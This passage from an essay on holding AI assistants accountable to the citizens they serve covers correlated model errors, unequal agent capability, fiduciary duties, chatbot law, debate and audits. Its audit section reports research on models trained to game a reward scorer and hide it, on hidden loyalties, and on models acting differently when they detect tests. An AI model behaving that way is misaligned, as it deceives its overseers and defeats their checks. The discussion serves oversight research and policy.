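The formula describes how much averaging reduces error, not how often a majority would be right, and the correlations come from different tasks. Even so, if a million tenants asked whether the agency's new income model was fair, together they would learn little more than one tenant would.

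When assistants check individual payments, each reads a different letter, so together they can find many separate mistakes. But if the assistant wrongly treats holiday overtime as regular earnings, every copy of it, including a neighbour's, will miss letters that make the same mistake. Human advisers make mistakes too, but they are less likely to all make the same one. However, once somebody discovers an error in a shared assistant, the developer can correct it for everyone at once.

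### When the agency can afford a better system

Kulveit has a different objection to individual AI representatives, which would apply even if their errors were unrelated. States and companies would presumably have representatives too, and whoever spends more on computing power would have the stronger ones. Kulveit expects that a cheap model working for him would lose to a company's best model running at full power.

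Companies can already hire better lawyers than most people can, and Kulveit thinks AI would make this imbalance worse. A company now has to rely on people to do its thinking, and an individual can sometimes outwit them. AI removes that limit. A company or state could also have its AI systems share information and follow one strategy, while each citizen's assistant serves a person with her own aims. Citizens could therefore lose influence even if their assistants were as capable as the systems used by companies and states. He concludes that, besides capable assistants, citizens need something like a state whose institutions aim to empower them.

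Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) supports the point about unequal capability. In this experiment, AI agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In two of the four versions of the market, the company randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals. Opus also got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

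The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals about as fair as the others did, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale. This was a small pilot among volunteers from one company, and the disadvantage isn't always so large. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's.

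A tribunal decides the tenant's benefit appeal by applying a rule, not through bargaining, so a weak assistant with the right pay slip can beat a powerful one that has no good answer. She is at a greater disadvantage when the agency argues that its income model is reasonable, because a stronger system could produce more analysis than her assistant can assess.

Some readers who replied to Kulveit were more hopeful. One proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful assistant, and that these assistants debate under fixed rules in something like a huge parliament. Rich citizens would then not have more powerful assistants than poor ones, but the government would run the assistants that are supposed to watch it.

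Another reply was that assistants with shared values could coordinate much better than people do, so companies wouldn't have all the advantage. This is plausible for tenants. If 5,000 shift workers gave permission, their assistants could compare payments and find a pattern that no one worker's payments would show. But assistants probably coordinate most easily when they run on the same model, and then they are also most likely to share mistakes. The pooled payments would still help, because they add new evidence and not just more opinions about existing evidence.

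*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a more general reason for optimism. People would lose influence slowly, so they could study the problem as it developed and use AI to help them respond. That is an advantage over a sudden takeover, but it depends on people noticing that they are losing. In Anthropic's experiment, the participants with weaker agents did not notice.

Remedies discussed in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) include guaranteeing everyone a basic agent and letting agents deal only with others of similar capability. Matching agents by capability wouldn't help the tenant, since she can't take her claim to a less capable agency, but a basic assistant might help her a great deal. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that richer people could use premium agents to get better results from public services, but also suggests that publicly provided agents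 could fill in forms and pursue benefits for people who now miss out.

### Whether the tenant could monitor a stronger assistant

If the tenant had a stronger assistant, it would be more evenly matched with the agency, but the gap between her and the assistant would widen. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers an extreme version of this problem, in which a superintelligent system holds limited government powers. Rost argues that delegation presupposes a principal who can monitor the agent, assess its performance and take the powers back.

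Central banks meet this condition. Most legislators couldn't set interest rates well, but with help from staff economists they can see whether the bank has met its inflation target, question its leaders and eventually replace them. If the bank explains itself poorly, the other checks still work. Rost thinks these checks would fail together if the system were far more capable than all its overseers, because each requires somebody who can judge the system's performance.

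One objection is that the argument is circular. Democratic theory assumes that citizens can understand and challenge those who govern them, so it will inevitably reject a ruler they can't understand. Rost replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely pass the accountability test. The failure of the extreme case then reveals an assumption the theory had never needed to state.

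Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see, perhaps because a company keeps it secret, from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw it. The housing-benefit agency's income model is of the first kind. Its three-to-one ratio is hidden, but a tenant could understand it in a few minutes. Rost's argument becomes more relevant if assistants start to analyse institutions in ways that no auditor or adviser can follow. A second assistant would then only lengthen Hardwig's chain, unless someone could judge its work. Rost suggests that several systems with different goals might check one another, but they could still make the same mistakes.

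### Whether checking is easier than deciding

An assistant weaker than the agency's system can still be useful if checking a decision is easier than making it. Goel and colleagues note that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks where this is true.

Checking whether the agency misclassified the tenant's overtime is one such task, since she or a tribunal can compare her pay slip with the rule the assistant cites. They need to look up the rule themselves, because Manrique and colleagues found that only about half the legal provisions their models cited were correct, and some didn't exist. Confirming that a decision contains no mistakes is harder, since it means going through every rule that might apply.

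Checking the agency's forecast of the tenant's income for the next six months is different, because the assistant has to make its own forecast, which is just as difficult. No document can show which forecast is better if the two disagree, and they may share an error even if they agree. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

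After six months, her pay slips will show what she actually earned. But one wrong forecast doesn't prove the method was bad, because she may have had an unusually quiet winter. Comparing thousands of forecasts with what tenants later earned would show whether the agency overestimates irregular incomes, but her assistant can't see other tenants' files.

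## Ways to make the assistant answerable to the citizen

By Bovens's test, the developer is barely accountable to the tenant, who can do little more than cancel her subscription. Some proposed remedies would change the developer's duties to her or how much control the developer has. Others would have auditors, rival assistants or groups of citizens do the judging.

### A legal duty of loyalty

Clients often can't tell whether a doctor or lawyer is serving them well, so the law makes these professionals fiduciaries, who must put the client's interests before their own. Balkin (2015) proposed that many online companies should owe their users a similar duty as "information fiduciaries". These companies also encourage people to trust them, and users can't monitor them because the companies keep their operations secret. Balkin expects their duties to be more limited than a doctor's.

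His proposal is about what companies do with the information they get from users. A developer could keep the tenant's pay slips confidential and still train the assistant to describe the agency too favorably. To protect her from that, the duty would also have to cover what the company tells her.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, describes a duty of this broader kind. Developers have wide discretion over things that matter to users, who can't protect themselves and come to rely on the developer's judgement. Lange argues that a developer is a fiduciary only if it has also undertaken to act for the user, since employers too have discretion over things that matter to their staff. In Lange's view, a developer does this by designing an assistant that seems attentive to the user's interests and invites her to depend on it. An ordinary assistant would qualify if she had used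 it for months and trusted it with personal details.

The developer would then owe her four duties:

- **Loyalty.** It may not put its own interests, or a third party's, above hers.
- **Care.** It must look for harms that she can't see herself, such as a gradual change over months of conversations.
- **Good faith.** It may change the assistant only for purposes that fit what she can reasonably expect.
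- **Candour.** It must tell her what she needs to know to protect herself, and warn her before it makes important changes.

A developer can breach the duty of loyalty without harming anyone. Lange gives the example of a trustee who invests the trust's money in a business she profits from. She is in breach even if the investment does well, because she had a personal interest in the decision. This rule would help the tenant, who could rarely prove that a slanted report had cost her money. A regulator acting for her would only need to show that the developer had let its hopes of selling to the agency affect how it trained the assistant.

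Under Lange's scheme, a developer must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict, for example by separating the teams involved and keeping records that outsiders can review. If that fails too, it must stop the activity. Lange is mainly concerned with the pressure to keep people using a product, which is hard to neutralise because developers may train the model on measures of the same engagement that brings in money. A contract with the benefits agency would be easier to deal with, because the developer could turn it down.

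Hidden instructions could also breach a duty of loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a company secretly instructing an agent in ways that conflict with the user's requests.

The best-known critics of Balkin's idea are Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. Their main example is Facebook, and their *Symposium* summarises why they think the idea doesn't suit it. Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, who often gain from what is bad for users, and only advertisers pay the company. Facebook doesn't give users expert judgements about their own cases, as a doctor does, and it doesn't need so much personal data to run a communications network. Most users also don't understand what they have agreed to. In surveys, more than two-thirds didn't know that Facebook collected data to classify their interests.

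A paid assistant is much more like a doctor. The tenant pays for it, it advises her on her own case, and it needs to see her letters to do so. But she probably understands the arrangement no better than Facebook's users did. If the developer starts earning money from advertisers or the agency, it will again have a reason to put their interests ahead of hers.

Khan and Pozen also fear that a duty of loyalty would make people complacent about the power of large companies and less willing to regulate them. Lange responds by limiting the duty to assistants that people use over long periods, and by treating it as an addition to regulation and competition policy. That seems a fair reply, but Lange's duties are owed to individual users, and much of a developer's power comes from telling a million people the same thing. A developer that was perfectly loyal to each user could still mislead all of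 them at once by mistake.

### What the law requires so far

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that fiduciary duty doesn't currently extend to conversational AI, so a chatbot could favour an advertiser without the user's knowledge.

A few legislators want to change this. The North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), a senate bill, would forbid companies to design chatbots in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests. Its "duty of loyalty in influence" would rule out steering users towards results that are bad for them. The tenant might use this against a developer that softened its reports on the agency, if she could persuade a court that protesting less was against her interests. But the bill exempts government bodies that provide chatbots for official purposes, so its duties would not apply to a state-run assistant.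 The bill went to a committee in May 2026. A senator also proposed a loyalty duty for chatbots in the North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026).

Most chatbot bills have narrower aims than a general duty of loyalty. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 American states, and such a duty was not among their six most common themes. Those themes included telling users that they are talking to a machine, protecting children and protecting data.

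A New York law comes closer than any other new law to regulating what an assistant tells people, but it protects only children. According to The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), the governor signed it on 28 October 2026, and from January 2027 it will forbid chatbots to flatter minors or behave sycophantically towards them. Adults also have reason to want an assistant that doesn't just agree with them, but extending the rule to them would be harder to defend, since many like being agreed with and can choose for themselves.

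*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model text for legislators that would protect adults as well. Companies couldn't use people's conversations to choose or tailor advertisements, and users could download their conversations in a format that other software can read. The tenant could then take her history to a new assistant, which would make it easier to leave a bad one. Government bodies would need a warrant to obtain conversations, so the agency couldn't simply demand to see how she was preparing her appeal. Two members of Congress introduced a federal version in July 2026, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that helped write the model text.

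For now, adults have to rely mostly on ordinary consumer law. The Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Such cases can punish companies for false claims about a product, but they would be much harder to win if an assistant told the tenant only true things, selected to favour the agency.

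### Assistants that users control

A loyalty duty governs how the developer behaves but leaves it in charge of the assistant. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) propose taking away some of that control. They expect most AI agents to become "platform agents", which stand between people and the rest of the internet and serve the company that runs them. They want developers to instead build "agent advocates" that would represent only the user. An advocate could run on the user's own computer or in a private, encrypted part of a data centre, where she could see what it did with her data.

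Kapoor and colleagues make three demands:

- **Public access to models and computing power.** Small companies could build advocates on models that no platform owns. Otherwise they would depend on a large rival that might change its terms.
- **Open standards.** Agents from different makers could work together, and each would carry a credential showing what it is and who answers for it. The credential might also certify that it owes a fiduciary duty to its user.
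- **Market regulation.** Platforms couldn't block other companies' agents, and users could take their data with them when they switched.

Running the assistant on the tenant's own computer would solve the problem of the developer changing it overnight. The tenant could keep a version that had worked for her, and nobody could slip an advertiser's message into its instructions.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer the convenience of a platform's assistant, that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed, and that companies that build advocates may be tempted to turn them into platforms later. But they argue that agents can make switching easier than it used to be, for example by gathering messages from several services in one place, and that even a partial move towards advocates would help.

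The tenant also can't tell what a model has learned just by controlling it. A company that releases an open model publishes the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves, but nobody can find a political slant by reading them. Many strong open models come from Chinese companies, which have to follow the state's content rules. Users can sometimes get round this censorship, as Kapoor and colleagues note, but only if they know it is there.

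There may also be nobody to hold responsible when a model on a citizen's own computer gets something wrong. Lange leaves open whether anyone would owe her a fiduciary duty in that case. The original developer no longer controls the model, and holding the citizen responsible as its owner would not compensate her. A tenants' association might be a better owner, because it could choose and test a model for its members and would have to answer to them if it chose badly.

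### Publicly funded models

Governments can also pay for models that no company controls. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released one called Apertus in September 2025, along with its training methods and the means to reconstruct its training data. Researchers can therefore check that data for slant, which they can't do with most open models.

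The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Its makers estimated that training it would take about 90 days on 4,096 processors, or roughly 8.8 million processor-hours. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that comes to about $18 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. A rich country can easily afford this, but the model was only roughly as good as Meta's Llama 3 from the year before and well behind the best commercial models.

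The large version of the model also needs 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, far more than a phone or ordinary laptop has. The smaller version has 8 billion parameters, and compressing each to half a byte reduces it to about 4 gigabytes, which would fit on many phones. However, this version is less capable. It might still be able to compare pay slips with a rule, but it would be poor at explaining why an agency had chosen its software.

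Using a state-funded assistant to watch the state is somewhat odd. Publishing the model partly addresses this worry, because a government can't secretly alter copies that people have already downloaded. But most tenants would probably use a hosted version, and the host could rewrite the assistant's instructions just as a private company can.

### Inspecting the model

The tenant could leave the developer in control and have experts inspect its work. Published rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, give the experts a standard to apply. If a company has promised that its assistant will be objective, a journalist who finds a slanted answer can ask the company to explain the discrepancy. But publishing rules doesn't prove that the model follows them, and users usually can't confirm that the published instructions are the ones in use.

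Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in research led by Anthropic, tested whether auditors could discover something a developer had hidden. They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated scorer used in its training, even when this made its answers worse. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong because it had learned that the scorer rated recipes with chocolate more highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal what it was doing. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the objective, but the team that could only talk to the model did not.

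Later research has tried to automate such audits. An AI agent that Anthropic described in July 2025 found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when another agent combined the results of many investigations. In 2026 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country. Their auditing agent did best with tools that required only conversation with the model, which is encouraging for outsiders, who often can't get any other access. But success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so an auditor who finds nothing can't be sure that the model has no hidden behaviour.

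The problem in these experiments was also simpler than it would be with the tenant's assistant, because someone had deliberately planted a behaviour and the auditors knew to look for one. If her assistant came to favour the agency because developers corrected its errors unevenly, an auditor would find no hidden objective, only a long series of small decisions. Lange's proposal that developers record their reasons for such decisions would help more here than inspecting the model.

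A California law signed in September 2026 requires companies that let children use companion chatbots to assess the risks and submit to independent audits, with most of the duties starting in July 2027. Mondaq's *Adam's Law* (2026) expects the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots too. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to WashU Law, aims to prevent catastrophes. Neither law requires anyone to check whether an assistant slants its political answers or is loyal to adult users.

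Developers have also made promises. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. That month six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for external auditors. All these commitments are voluntary and mainly concern the dangers of very powerful AI.

Stronger powers could resemble those in the North Carolina bill, which would let state inspectors examine a chatbot's source code and underlying model and test how it responds in different situations. These powers would apply only to chatbots that deal substantially with health, but legislators could write similar rules for assistants that report on public bodies. Inspectors who work for the government might press developers to treat the government gently. An inspectorate that reported to parliament or the courts would be safer, and it could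 publish its tests so that others could repeat them.

### What the tenant could verify herself

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what AI researchers at Google think people should demand of systems that gather and interpret knowledge for them. They want such a system to show that it is competent, make claims that others could prove wrong if they were false, and behave as an honest and careful person would. They also want it to carry a secure digital credential with details such as its developer and model version. The tenant could check only some of these requirements.

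| What the assistant should do | What the tenant can check | What she can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Be competent, and stay accurate as facts change | Whether it applied the current rule correctly to her pay slips | How often it makes mistakes on other tenants' cases |
| Verify its sources | Whether a paragraph it cites exists and supports the claim | Whether it ignored a document she has never heard of |
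| Make claims that others can prove wrong | Whether its evidence fits the facts she knows, and whether its predictions come true | Whether the reasoning it gives is how it reached the answer |
| Be honest about what it doesn't know | Whether it ever expresses doubt or corrects itself | Whether claims it calls 80 per cent likely are true 80 per cent of the time |
| Carry a credential | Who made it, and whether the version has changed | How the new version differs in what it tells her |

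She would gain most from claims that could be proved wrong. Marchal and colleagues suggest that a system should state the conditions that would invalidate its conclusion. Her assistant could say, "This explanation is wrong if your payment stays low once the holiday weeks drop out of the calculation." She could check that herself without understanding the income model. She could also find out this way if the agency changed its system and the old explanation stopped being true. This would work less well for claims about the agency's motives, because she might have to wait years for any evidence.

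Marchal and colleagues recognise that explanations have limits. Models don't reliably give the real reasons for their answers, and people may ignore a long explanation or trust the system more just because it gives one. They suggest letting users see the evidence behind a claim when they want to. They also want the public to help decide how much error is acceptable, and companies to keep a public log of important changes to their models. The tenant could use such a log to decide when to recheck an old explanation, if somebody had worked out what each change did.

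### Setting assistants against each other

The tenant might learn more from two assistants that disagree than from one that tries to be fair. The simplest way to compare them is to give the same documents to assistants from different companies and ask each for an account before showing it the other's. If one mentions an audit that the other left out, she can ask about that audit. If they agree, she has learned less than it seems, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

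In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more structured method, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one, so that a judge who knew less than either debater could still reach the right answer.

Experiments partly support this. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Judges who heard a debate were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those who heard from one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help.

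Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of questions, with weaker AI models as the judges. Debate did better than a single adviser assigned at random to defend one answer. It also clearly did better than judges answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see, but the results of that comparison on other questions were mixed. The tenant is like the judges who couldn't see the text, since her assistants have read the agency's audits and she hasn't.

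Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested claims closer to politics, about COVID-19 and climate change. People judged the claims more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue than after hearing from one. Sceptics improved, though less than people who already held mainstream views.

In all of these experiments the researchers knew the right answer, but the agency may have had several reasons for buying its system, or may never have recorded any. If one assistant argues that the agency wanted to please auditors and the other that it wanted to save money, the tenant may choose between them when the main reason was a minister's promise. A dishonest debater can also build an argument so long that its opponent can't find the mistake, a problem that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. And if one developer supplies both debaters, both may leave out the same document.

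Some of these problems have partial remedies. The judge can allow answers such as "both" and "nobody knows", and can insist that debaters quote documents she can open. Debaters from different makers are less likely to share a commercial interest. Listening to the argument still takes time, so the tenant would probably keep debates for rare occasions, such as deciding how to vote when benefits policy is an issue.

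### Citizens' assemblies

A group of ordinary people could also do this work for everyone else. In a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen cross-section of the public spends days or months studying an issue and questioning experts and advocates, then makes recommendations. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren (2012) argue that other citizens can treat an assembly as a trusted information proxy, relying on its judgement when they lack the time to study the issue themselves. Warren and John Gastil (2015) develop the idea as a response to how much citizens must understand in a modern democracy.

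The tenant would have better reasons to trust an assembly than to trust a developer. The assembly's members have no product to sell and don't need to win re-election, and some probably have lives like hers. Because they meet as a group and can publish the evidence they heard, outsiders can see how they reached their conclusions. On Lupia and McCubbins's account, she could learn from the members because they seem both to know more than she does and to share her interests.

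There is some evidence that voters use assemblies in this way. In 2004 an assembly of 160 people in British Columbia studied voting systems for most of a year and recommended a new one. In the referendum that followed, 57.7 per cent voted for it, just short of the required 60 per cent. Surveys found that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal, even though many knew little about the proposed system. In Oregon, panels of about two dozen voters have studied ballot measures for several days and written a page about each for the official voters' guide. Gastil and colleagues found that reading these pages improved voters' knowledge of the measures, so the panels passed on some information as well as a recommendation.

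Lafont's objection to blind deference applies if the public has to accept what an assembly decides, but it is much weaker when the assembly only advises and everyone else still votes. In practice, though, assemblies are slow and expensive, while an agency or a developer can update its software every month. Whoever chooses the questions and the experts can also influence the result, though letting opposing groups pick some of the experts would reduce that risk.

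A citizens' assembly would be better at setting standards for assistants than at checking their daily reports. It could decide, for example, that an assistant reporting on a benefits agency must mention underpayments whenever it mentions overpayments. Ordinary people can make that judgement about fairness without knowing how a language model works, and auditors could then test whether the assistant follows the rule.

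### Watchdogs and journalists

Professional watchdogs can do the continuous checking. Marchal and colleagues want governments and private funders to support journalists, librarians and other people who look after public knowledge, because AI systems also depend on their work. For example, someone has to carry out an investigation before an assistant can summarise it.

A Dutch case illustrates what such an investigation can find. In 2023 the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an analysis of software that Rotterdam had used to pick out welfare recipients for fraud checks. The journalists had obtained the model and its training data, so they could change a person's details and see how the risk score moved. They found that being a woman or having poor Dutch could raise the score. A claimant could not have learned this from her own file, however good her assistant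 was.

Watchdogs could examine assistants as well as agencies. Suppose an assistant slants one report in every hundred, and a benefits adviser would recognise the slant if she saw it. If she checked 20 of a tenant's reports, she would have only an 18 per cent chance of finding a slanted one (1 − 0.99²⁰). A charity whose advisers checked 300 reports would have a 95 per cent chance. AI tools could help the charity sort through the reports, but people would have to check a random sample themselves, in case the tools missed the same slant.

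The charity could invent tenants and ask the assistant about their cases, but models can sometimes detect tests and may then behave differently. To avoid this, the charity could ask real tenants to donate their reports with the personal details removed, which would be easier if the law let tenants download their conversations in a usable form. It could then compare reports from many tenants and publish the misleading ones so that the agency, the developer and rival companies could respond.
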